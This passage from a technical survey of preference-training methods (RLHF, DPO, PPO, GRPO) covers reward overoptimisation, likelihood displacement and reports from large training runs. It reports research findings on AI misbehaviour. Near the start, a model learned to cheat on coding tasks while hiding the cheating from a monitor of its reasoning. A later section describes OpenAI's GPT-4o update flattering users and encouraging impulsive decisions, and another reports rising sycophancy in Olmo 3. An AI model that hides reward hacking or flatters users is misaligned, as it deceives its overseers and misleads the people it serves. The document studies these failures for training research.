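At common KL weights, though, the optimal policy changes very steeply with reward. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, and retraining changes the first answer's reward lead from −0.02 to +0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted preference for that answer rises from 49.5 to 50.5 per cent.

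| $\beta$ | Probability of the first answer before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.01 | 12% | 88% |

A larger $\beta$ lowers the optimal policy's average reward, which can fall short of the best answer's by up to $\beta$ times the logarithm of one over that answer's reference probability. For a one-in-a-million answer and $\beta = 0.1$, the gap can reach 1.4 points. An entropy bonus lowers reward in a similar way, and over all possible texts it also favours gibberish, as Xiao and colleagues found.

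The same sensitivity can be useful. If short and long solutions earn equal rewards, a slight penalty on length makes the short ones optimal. Xu also applies the theorem to an experiment in which a model cheated on coding tasks. When developers penalised reasoning that revealed the cheating, the model learned to cheat while hiding it. The change of strategy was abrupt, but the penalty may have been large, whereas the theorem is about arbitrarily small changes in reward.

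### What a gold model leaves out

The gold model in these experiments gives each answer one score, so the experiments leave out cyclic preferences and disagreement between annotators. Any failure in them therefore comes from the proxy reward model or the optimiser.

The labels can also be unrealistically clean. Gao and colleagues always marked the higher-scoring answer as the winner because they found that randomly drawn labels gave noisier results. This choice seems to matter less for the general shape of the curves, since Aouad and colleagues found that their formula also fitted noisy Bradley–Terry labels.

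A more serious worry is that a gold model is itself a learned approximation of human judgement. At a KL divergence of 200, a policy writes answers unlike any that people compared, and the gold score may be as unreliable as the proxy's. Gold and proxy models often have similar designs and training data, so they may make the same errors, and an answer that both overrate counts as an improvement. Overoptimisation may therefore begin earlier with real people than gold-model experiments suggest. Ackermann and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-4.1 nano as the annotator, and their method again beat PPO, by 70.4 per cent to 57.0 per cent, but that replaces one model's judgement with another's.

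To check the curves against people, researchers would have to collect human judgements at many points along a training run, and the differences between neighbouring points are small. Detecting a fall in win rate from 55 to 52 per cent by the usual statistical standards would take about 4,400 human comparisons at each of the two points.

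## Experiments on DPO: preferred answers that lose probability

DPO has no separate reward model that can become outdated, but it can make preferred answers less likely. Its loss depends only on the gap $h$ between the preferred and rejected answers, so the loss can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's likelihood falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024).

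### Where the probability goes

Suppose a model can answer a prompt with "No", "Never" or "Yes", and the data contain only one comparison, with "No" preferred to "Never". The last two columns of the table show policies with the same DPO loss.

| Answer | Before training | After: "No" gains | After: "No" loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 85% | 89.3% | 13.5% |
| Never (rejected) | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
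| Yes (not compared) | 10% | 10% | 86.4% |
| DPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In both cases the odds of "No" against "Never" have risen from 17 to about 126, so $h = 2$. The loss does not depend on how much probability "Yes" gets.

Training on this comparison doesn't always make "No" more likely, though it would if every answer had its own adjustable number. A language model instead computes the score of each possible next token (its *logit*) from two vectors, one that represents the text so far and one that belongs to the token. Changing the first vector changes every token's logit.

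The effect is easier to see if each vector is a single number, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Raising the text's number by 2 adds 2 to the logit of "Yes", subtracts 2 from that of "No" and subtracts 4 from that of "Never". The gap between "No" and "Never" grows by 2, as the loss requires. These changes produce the last column of the table.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version for one prompt and one-token answers. If $W_z$ is the vector of token $z$, the preferred token's log-probability is pushed down more strongly the larger this quantity is:

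$$\langle W_{y_w}, W_{y_l}\rangle + \sum_{z \ne y_w, y_l} \pi(z)\,\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle.$$

The first term is large when the preferred and rejected tokens have similar vectors. The second is large when other likely tokens lie in the direction from the rejected token to the preferred one, as "Yes" does in the example. Training also changes the token vectors, which pushes the preferred token's probability up, so that probability falls only if the downward effects are larger.

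### Experiments with one prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They first fine-tuned three models to give the preferred token, then ran DPO with a single prompt per run. The table gives averages over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of preferred token before | Lowest during training | Notable tokens that gained |
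|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 96% | 27% | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 85% | 1% | "Yes", and another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 65% | 44% | "yes", "Yeah", and other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 99% | 3% | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 98% | 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never", and other forms of "sure" |

The largest fall in probability in the table is harmless. Llama-3-8B almost stopped giving "Yes", but much of the probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes". But when OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", it became more likely to give an answer with the opposite meaning. Whether displacement is harmful therefore depends on which answers gain probability, not on how much the preferred answer loses.

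Earlier explanations for displacement included long answers, conflicts between training examples, and the supervised stage before DPO. None of these is necessary, since displacement occurred in runs with one prompt and one-token answers, and also without supervised fine-tuning. It also occurred with IPO, whose finite target limits the gap between the two answers but does not fix the probability of either.

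### Safety training that reduced refusals

The same group then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request in a safety benchmark, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred, and a reward model broke ties. DPO then trained each model on its own pairs.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
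|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training requests, and they fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. The training did not reward helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the fall. In over 70 per cent of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Training on such a pair lowers the probability of the dispreferred refusal. The preferred refusal can also lose probability because it is so similar, which leaves more probability for answers that comply.

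Razin and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained only on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal. But when they used a different set of answers, written by a range of models and rated by people, the preferred answers became more likely and refusals did not fall. The failure therefore depended on the pairs as well as the loss.

### Predicting which pairs cause it

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors at each position in the preferred answer, and $H_l$ the same for the rejected one. The *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) is

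$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The preferred answers gained probability in the groups with low scores, and lost more probability the higher a group's scores were. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the similarity of their final internal vectors, did not predict displacement.

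The score depends partly on the lengths of the answers. If any two internal vectors had the same positive inner product $c$, the score for a preferred answer of $n_w$ tokens and a rejected answer of $n_l$ tokens would be $c\,n_w(n_l - n_w)$, which is positive whenever the rejected answer is longer. Real inner products vary, but over 99 per cent of them were positive for Llama-3-8B. Razin and colleagues therefore divided by length before using the score to filter the safety data.

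Training on many pairs adds another source of displacement. In Kim and colleagues' test on a single comparison, the preferred answer became more likely, but after one step on a whole batch, many preferred answers became less likely. They attribute this partly to spillover between answers with similar meanings.

### Pushing down an unlikely answer

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace part of the problem to the way models turn logits into probabilities. Take a list of options with probabilities $\pi_i$ and apply one small gradient step of size $\eta$ that only pushes down option $j$. The log-probability of any other option $i$ then changes by about

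$$\eta\,\Big(\pi_i + \pi_j - \sum_k \pi_k^2\Big).$$

If four options have probabilities of 70, 20, 9 and 1 per cent, the sum of the squared probabilities is 0.54. Pushing down the 1 per cent option raises only the 70 per cent option and lowers the other two, which Ren and Sutherland call the *squeezing effect*. Pushing down the 70 per cent option raises all the others.

If both answers are single tokens, DPO's upward push on the preferred token exactly cancels this effect, because both pushes act on the same next-token distribution. The failures with one-token answers therefore come from the shared vectors. Longer answers soon diverge, and the pushes then no longer cancel because they act on distributions that follow different preceding text.

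To look for squeezing in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 comparisons and tracked the probability of many kinds of answer, including paraphrases of the compared ones. During DPO, the preferred answers, the rejected answers and the paraphrases all lost probability. The average log-probability of a sequence made of the model's most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability may be why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

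The account also gives a reason to train on the model's own answers. A rejected answer that the model wrote is usually fairly likely, so lowering its probability does less damage than lowering the probability of an answer from another source. But Razin and colleagues' safety pairs came from the models themselves, and refusals still fell, so using the model's own answers is not enough if the two answers in a pair are too similar.

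### Win rates that rise and then fall

Preferred answers can lose probability without the model getting worse. Suppose they are typical of what the reference policy writes, as they should be if supervised fine-tuning used the same answers. Then the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over them is roughly $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which cannot be positive. Any change to the policy, good or bad, then makes the preferred answers less likely on average.

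*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* makes this argument and tests whether quality falls too. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise online posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, another offline loss, each with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence from the reference policy grew, the win rate rose and then fell. The win rate also rose at first as preferred answers lost probability, then fell as they lost more.

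With weak KL penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. IPO was less prone to decline, and with the largest model it showed little or none. The DPO loss and the share of pairs that the policy ordered correctly both had almost no relation to the win rate, so a developer who watched only these two numbers could miss the decline.

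A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted these win rates about as well as Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning. The cause of the decline may also differ from that in reinforcement learning. In a toy task with a single comparison between two sequences of actions, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

### Raising the preferred answer directly

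The most direct remedy is to add $-\lambda\log\pi(y_w)$ to the loss, which penalises the model when the preferred answer is unlikely. In the "No" and "Never" example with $\lambda = 1$, this term is 0.11 for the policy that favours "No" and 2.0 for the one that favours "Yes", so the two policies no longer have the same loss.

In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, adding such a term prevented the fall in refusals. Filtering raised refusal rates more, but they kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores, and keeping more than 15 per cent brought the problem back. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues that difficult pairs are still useful if training treats them differently instead of discarding them.

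*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that adding a likelihood term largely kept preferred answers from losing probability. The paper did not test whether they would have lost probability without the term, so the result is weak evidence that the term was responsible.

### Weakening the push on the rejected answer

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected answer's log-ratio by a factor $s$ between 0 and 1. They prove that, after one gradient step, the preferred answer's log-probability exceeds its value under DPO by $(1-s)u$. The term $u$ is positive when the gradients for the two answers point in similar directions, which was the case for 71 per cent of the UltraFeedback test pairs they checked. The drawback is usually a smaller gap between the answers. When they tried $s = 1.05$, the model soon produced unreadable text.

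On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4o scored out of 10, the method helped only with some settings:

| Setting | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| $s = 0.5$ | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| $s = 0.9$ | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| $s = 0.95$ | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| $s$ rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Of the 16 settings tested, 7 beat DPO for Llama and 3 for Qwen, so picking the best setting afterwards exaggerates the benefit. The reported perplexity on the preferred answers is 4.5, against 19.0 for DPO. This confirms that the preferred answers are more likely than under DPO, but it does not show that the model writes better answers.

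As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before running DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO pushes them down. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model to an ordinary DPO model 69 per cent of the time, and Claude did so 60 per cent of the time. Before DPO, both judges had slightly preferred the ordinary model.

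Another option is to change the optimiser. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) compute each gradient after slightly shifting the parameters of the model's last layer. In tests on GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, this made preferred answers more likely and stopped the most likely answers from gaining probability.

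### Changing the divergence

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, replace the KL penalty. Let $t = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. Their penalty is

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f(t),$$

and the corresponding loss uses $\beta f'(t)$ as the answer's implied score. The choice $f(t) = t\log t$ gives KL and ordinary DPO.

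They prove that the same loss also arises from an objective whose penalty covers only the answers in the data. Suppose some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward as those in it, and $f$ is smallest at $t = c$, with $c$ no greater than 1. If an answer in the data has $t$ above $c$, moving probability from it to the answer outside the data reduces the penalty without lowering the reward. So at the optimum, every answer in the data has at most $c$ times its original probability. For KL, $c = 1/e$, so the preferred and rejected answers both fall to 37 per cent or less of their original probabilities.

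Pipano and colleagues prove that ruling this out requires an $f$ whose minimum is at $t = 1$ or above, but they do not prove that such an $f$ is sufficient. The ordinary optimum is also a solution of the loss, so the theorem shows which outcomes the loss allows but does not establish which one training reaches.

Their method, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = \tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is not convex and has its minimum at $t = 1$. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise posts at $\beta = 0.01$, and used GPT-4 to compare the trained model's summaries with the starting model's.

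| Passes through the data | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO prevented the collapse but barely improved on the starting model, perhaps partly because of the shape of $f$. The preferred answer's implied score is $\beta\log(t)/t$, which is highest at $t = e$, so the loss does not reward making that answer more than about 2.7 times as likely. That is a small change for a whole text. Preferred answers still lost probability on average, though much less than under DPO.

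Of the preferred answers whose probability fell during the first pass of DPO, 99.6 per cent lost more probability in each of the next three passes, compared with 4.2 per cent under SquaredPO. The DPO policy was still moving away from these answers when training ended.

### Comparisons across models and remedies

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) compares several remedies on Pythia-410M, using 5,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset. Its method, Gate-DPO, reduces the gradient that lowers a rejected answer's probability once the answer's tokens have become very unlikely. Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls the implied scores towards fixed targets. The table shows average changes in log-probability.

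| Method | Preferred answers | Gap between preferred and rejected | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | 14.5 | −27.6 |
| Fine-tuning on both answers, then DPO | −12.2 | 8.9 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | 14.8 | −25.1 |
| IPO | −1.0 | 8.5 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | 7.8 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO (token-level version) | +1.3 | 8.9 | −3.9 |

A change of −11.9 in log-probability makes a text about 150,000 times less likely. Spread evenly over 100 tokens, it lowers each token's probability by 11 per cent. Ren and Sutherland's remedy somewhat protected unrelated answers from losing probability, but not the preferred ones, and DPO-Shift made little difference.

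Displacement varied widely between models. On the same dataset, DPO changed the preferred answers' log-probability by −6.2 for Qwen1.5-7B but only −0.06 for LLaMA-7B. The two models are about the same size, so size alone cannot explain the difference. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B's preferred answers became more likely.

Limiting the fall in preferred answers' probability did not reliably improve the answers. Gated versions won 52 to 69 per cent of comparisons with the ungated ones, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Cal-DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 4.6 per cent, against 9.4 for plain DPO. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correction for multiple comparisons. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that pushing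 down the probability of rejected answers helps DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning.

The 2026 experiments confirm that displacement is common, but they mostly reuse models released in 2023 and 2024. No model in these tests has more than about 8 billion parameters. Across the experiments, the same DPO loss led to different policies depending on the starting model, the similarity of the paired answers and the number of training steps. The Pythia results suggest that a larger model might be less vulnerable, but a developer would have to measure which answers gain probability to find out.

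## Reports from large training runs

Developers of larger models face the same problems but can experiment less, because every run is expensive. They watch a few curves during a run, change the algorithm if one looks wrong, and afterwards choose among the saved checkpoints. Their reports describe what happens at full scale but seldom isolate a cause.

### How PPO, GRPO and RLOO update the policy

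PPO treats each token as a separate choice. Let $\rho$ be the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. Let $A$ be the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the answer did than expected. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" replaces a value outside the range with the nearest limit. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, the objective rises until the token is 1.2 times as likely as before, and is flat beyond that. With a negative advantage, it is flat once the token's probability has fallen to 0.8 times its old value. A flat objective has no gradient, so nothing pushes the ratio further. But nothing pulls it back either if updates for other tokens carry it past the limit.

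PPO estimates the expected score with a second network about as large as the policy. Two newer methods do without this network by sampling several answers to each prompt and comparing their scores. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average score of the other answers and doesn't divide. For four answers with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, GRPO's advantages are about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6, and RLOO's are about −2.7, −1.3, 0 and 4. Multiplying every score by ten would multiply RLOO's advantages by ten and leave GRPO's unchanged.

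The division changes the training objective. In the earlier example of a 51–49 split and a neutral reference policy, the RLHF optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ gives the majority's answer 60 per cent of the time. GRPO ignores the size of the lead, because when only two scores are possible, the advantages are the same however large the gap between them. With groups of eight fresh answers, the policy settles only when the majority's answer has a probability of at least 98 per cent, though the exact figure depends on how the trainer estimates the KL term. The distortion is smaller when a group contains many different answers, since their spread then sets the divisor. The Allen Institute for AI left the division out of reinforcement learning for the open models described in *Olmo 3* (2025), because it inflates the advantages on prompts where all the answers score about the same.

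### Signs of trouble

According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, researchers monitor the KL divergence closely during training, and a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. A rising reward is less informative. In a 2022 experiment that Lambert reproduces, researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against the first model. After about 150,000 training samples, the policy's gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second.

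Reports commonly warn that answers can grow far too long during training, because reward models often overrate long, confident answers. Lambert also mentions policies that repeat rare tokens that the reward model happens to score highly. A Bradley–Terry reward model's scores have no upper or lower limit, so one odd answer can get an extreme score and dominate an update.

Developers also track entropy. If it collapses, the answers in a group look alike and their scores barely differ. RLOO then provides little training signal, while GRPO magnifies the remaining differences, which may be mostly noise.

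Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, attribute part of the instability to giving a whole answer one score, which doesn't show how much each sentence contributed. Their method divides the score among sentences, then among the tokens in each sentence. They argue that dividing it directly among tokens would be more fine-grained than the preferences and would amplify noise.

### A small reward model and a large one

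Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, describe how NVIDIA trained reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Their reward models had 7 to 72 billion parameters and learned from 82,000 preference pairs. In early experiments with the smallest one, training collapsed, and they list three remedies:

- a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001;
- sequence-level averaging, which averages the loss within each answer before averaging over answers. With token-level averaging, an answer of 2,000 tokens counts ten times as much as one of 200;
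- reward shaping, which standardises the scores within a group and then squeezes them into the range from −1 to 1.

The table gives the best checkpoint from each run. Style control adjusts the Arena-Hard score for features such as length. AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Reward model | Settings | Step | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard with style control | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | KL penalty, token-level | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
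| 7B | KL penalty, sequence-level | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| 7B | KL penalty, sequence-level, shaping | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |
| 72B | KL penalty, sequence-level, shaping | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 73.8 |
| 72B | No KL penalty, token-level | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 75.0 |

Programming scores differed by less than a point between runs with the same reward model.

The remedies delayed collapse more than they prevented it, since Wang and colleagues chose every checkpoint from before the run collapsed. All three runs with the 7B reward model used the KL penalty, so its contribution can't be determined from the table. Wang and colleagues say that adding the penalty helps when training collapses early. Lambert says a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence, but Gao and colleagues found no such benefit in their gold-model experiments.

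Shaping allowed 400 more steps, during which the raw Arena-Hard score rose by 2 points while the style-controlled score and the mathematics score fell. The differences are small and may be noise, but they suggest that the longer run improved the style of the answers more than their substance.

The 72B reward model needed none of the remedies, but the 7B runs in the table also used an older, weaker policy. A cleaner comparison trained that older policy against reward models of several sizes. Answers kept getting longer with the 7B reward model, while their length stayed much steadier with the 72B one. The policy trained with the 72B model also scored about 3 points higher on AIME 2025. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the 7B model had scored 92.0 per cent and the 72B model 95.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues found that the reward model with the highest score on this test does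 not always produce the best policy.

Training also often became unstable, and sometimes collapsed, on prompts unlike those the reward model was trained on, so the team used only prompts from the reward model's dataset. We would expect this instability if the trouble comes from poor coverage.

The final recipe has no KL penalty and runs for about 800 steps, far too few to reach the optimum. The number of steps therefore limits how far the policy moves from the initial policy, as $\beta$ does in the theory.

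A stable run can still make the model worse at some tasks. The stage that raised Arena-Hard scores by 18 to 20 points also lowered the 8-billion-parameter models' scores by about 21 points on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a word limit. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward model, which gave high scores to qualities that conflict with strict instructions. A later stage with automatic checks more than recovered the loss. In early trials, however, that stage undid some of the gains from RLHF, because a badly written summary still passes a 300-word limit if it is short enough. The final policy therefore results from optimising several objectives in turn, and isn't the optimum of any one of them.

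### Reusing samples

Generating answers is slow, so trainers often take several gradient steps on the same batch. As they do, the policy moves away from the one that generated the batch, and the batch becomes less representative of the policy's current answers. Wang and colleagues instead take one step per batch and then sample again, so the ratio $\rho$ is always 1 and clipping has no effect.

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, measured how many times each batch can be used before training collapses. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using each batch up to 16 times. With GRPO, training collapsed at 8 uses for the two smaller models and at 16 for the largest. A program checked the answers, so the optimiser can cause collapse even without a stale or inaccurate reward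 model.

Splitting a fresh batch into as many as eight smaller updates did not cause collapse by itself, and neither did using each batch four times, but the two combined could.

Their alternative replaces clipping with a quadratic penalty:

$$\rho A - \frac{|A|}{2\epsilon}(\rho-1)^2.$$

For $A = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the penalised objective is highest at $\rho = 1.2$, where clipping also takes effect. If the ratio drifts to 1.5, the gradient of the clipped objective is zero, while that of the penalised objective is −1.5, which pulls the ratio back. Training then did not break down at 8 uses for any of the three model sizes, but at 16 uses it still did for the smallest and largest models.

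They also ran ordinary RLHF on Llama-3-8B with a learned reward model, comparing clipped RLOO with the same method under the quadratic penalty.

| | Before RLHF | RLOO | RLOO, no KL | Quadratic | Quadratic, no KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 3.5 | 18.2 | 16.4 | 17.1 | 16.1 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 5.2 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| IFEval | 59.6 | 47.0 | 44.1 | 55.6 | 54.2 |
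| Average of six general tests | 60.3 | 53.1 | 50.5 | 57.7 | 57.2 |

With RLOO, the reward rose quickly and the answers grew longer, and adjusting for length removes most of the gain in win rate. The quadratic penalty kept the length stable and preserved more of the model's other abilities. Some of this difference may be due to smaller steps. The reward rose more slowly with the penalty, so the policy may have stayed closer to the starting model, and stopping RLOO earlier might have had a similar effect. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence from the starting model would show whether this is the case.

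### DPO in developers' reports

Meta used DPO for the models described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the largest of which has 405 billion parameters. The team also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computation and gave better results, especially on IFEval.

Post-training took six rounds, each with new human comparisons of answers from the latest models. The reward model, which was used to select answers for supervised fine-tuning, was trained on all the comparisons collected so far. DPO used mainly the most recent ones, so the pairs stayed close to the current policy's outputs. The team discarded pairs whose two answers annotators had rated as similar.

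Meta's team made training more stable with two changes to the loss. First, they left out formatting tokens, such as the one that ends an answer. Both answers in a pair contain these tokens, so DPO pushes their likelihood up in one answer and down in the other. The team saw models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly, and suspected this conflict was the cause. Second, they added the likelihood term discussed earlier, with a weight of 0.2. At each stage they also averaged the parameters of models trained with different data or settings, so the released model is not the end point of any single run.

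*GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) tested the likelihood term on newer models, including Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 and 32 billion parameters, using groups of good and bad answers instead of single pairs. Several methods collapsed after early gains without the term, while runs with it improved steadily. In online training of a 4-billion-parameter model, the term raised the average mathematics score by 0.7 to 3.2 points, depending on the method. These figures compare each run's best checkpoint, so they don't reflect any later collapse.

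They divide each log-ratio by the answer's length, so their values of $\beta$, from 2 to 15, are not directly comparable with Meta's 0.1. For an answer of 500 tokens, a $\beta$ of 5 is equivalent to 0.01 in the ordinary loss.

The Olmo 3 team used DPO mainly to improve reasoning. For each of 200,000 prompts, the preferred answer came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, and no annotator compared them. The method comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which argues that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either answer. Performance fell when the Olmo team fine-tuned on the larger model's answers alone, but rose when they trained on the pairs with DPO.

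The larger model's response is preferred in every pair, so DPO faces the problem of unanimous labels described earlier. If the policy can learn to distinguish the two models' responses, the result depends on when training stops. The Olmo team found that early stopping matters. They made a single pass through the data, so the dataset size determined the number of steps, and they tuned that size together with the learning rate. Similarly, the experiments in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* typically gave slightly better results with a subset than with all 264,806 pairs.

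### A published failure

Developers seldom describe runs they abandoned. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) is an exception, about a 27-billion-parameter model converted to work with bytes instead of tokens. The model's developers deleted the weights of the preference-trained versions but published lessons from the logs.

The first attempt applied DPO to pairs of the model's own answers for 140 steps. The share of bad samples fell from 11.9 to 7.7 per cent, as intended. But accuracy on 300 school mathematics problems fell from 97.7 to 80.7 per cent, and the average output grew from 1,198 to 3,681 tokens. Fine-tuning on the shortest correct answers before DPO brought accuracy back to 92.7 per cent.

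By the third round only 0.2 per cent of samples were bad, but the model had nearly stopped reasoning. Of the 252 answers that included a reasoning passage, 211 had one shorter than 60 characters, and the median was 28. In both cases the measure the developers were targeting improved, while length changed uncontrollably, in opposite directions. This model's loss already included a likelihood term with the same weight as Meta's, so the term alone doesn't guarantee a good result.

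### The flattering GPT-4o

Training can also run smoothly and still produce a policy its developers did not want. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Lambert cites a case in which it congratulated a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

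OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

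A made-up example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.05 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces its lead by 0.02. With $\beta = 0.01$ and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, the optimal policy gives the honest answer 99 per cent of the time before the changes, 95 per cent after any one of them, and 27 per cent after all three.

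The incident is good evidence that a reward signal can look fine in isolation and still help produce a bad policy. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not say how the model would have behaved without the new ratings. OpenAI's account also doesn't show that the policy had converged, and more training might have made the model worse.

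The tests before release did not catch the problem. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery and released the update. If users did prefer the flattering answers at the time, a method that found the majority's favourite without error, or a Nash equilibrium, could have produced much the same policy. The fault would then lie in asking for immediate reactions rather than in how training combined the votes.

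This kind of drift can occur without user ratings. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during the DPO stage and persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training only on preference pairs from a large and a small model produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs judged by GPT.

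### Choosing when to stop

Loss is a poor guide to the best settings or stopping point. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik and Golebiowski (2026) found that the settings with the lowest validation loss were only weakly related to those with the best benchmark results. The best learning rate also varied with model size, and good settings for one dataset did not carry over to another. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* similarly reports that the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss did not have the highest win rate, and concludes that early stopping is not an option because nobody can monitor the win rate during training.

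Developers can test checkpoints directly, but this takes compute. The Olmo team used 10 to 20 per cent of its computing budget on evaluation while developing the recipe for its 7-billion-parameter model. It shortlisted checkpoints by benchmark scores, then tried them by hand in what it calls "vibe-tests".

Choosing the best checkpoint inflates the reported score. When the Olmo team repeated its evaluations, AlpacaEval scores for the same model varied with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If ten checkpoints were equally good, the highest score would still be about 1.9 points above the average, which is as large as many of the gains reported in papers. Selection also hides instability, because a run that peaks and then collapses can look the same in a results table as a run that levels off. To tell them apart, a developer has to keep training past the chosen checkpoint and publish the results.

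The Olmo team first released its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after DPO and 750 steps of reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. The rewards came mostly from automatic checks, with a language model judging chat answers. The team then continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

| Test | Supervised model | After DPO | 750 steps | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
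| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
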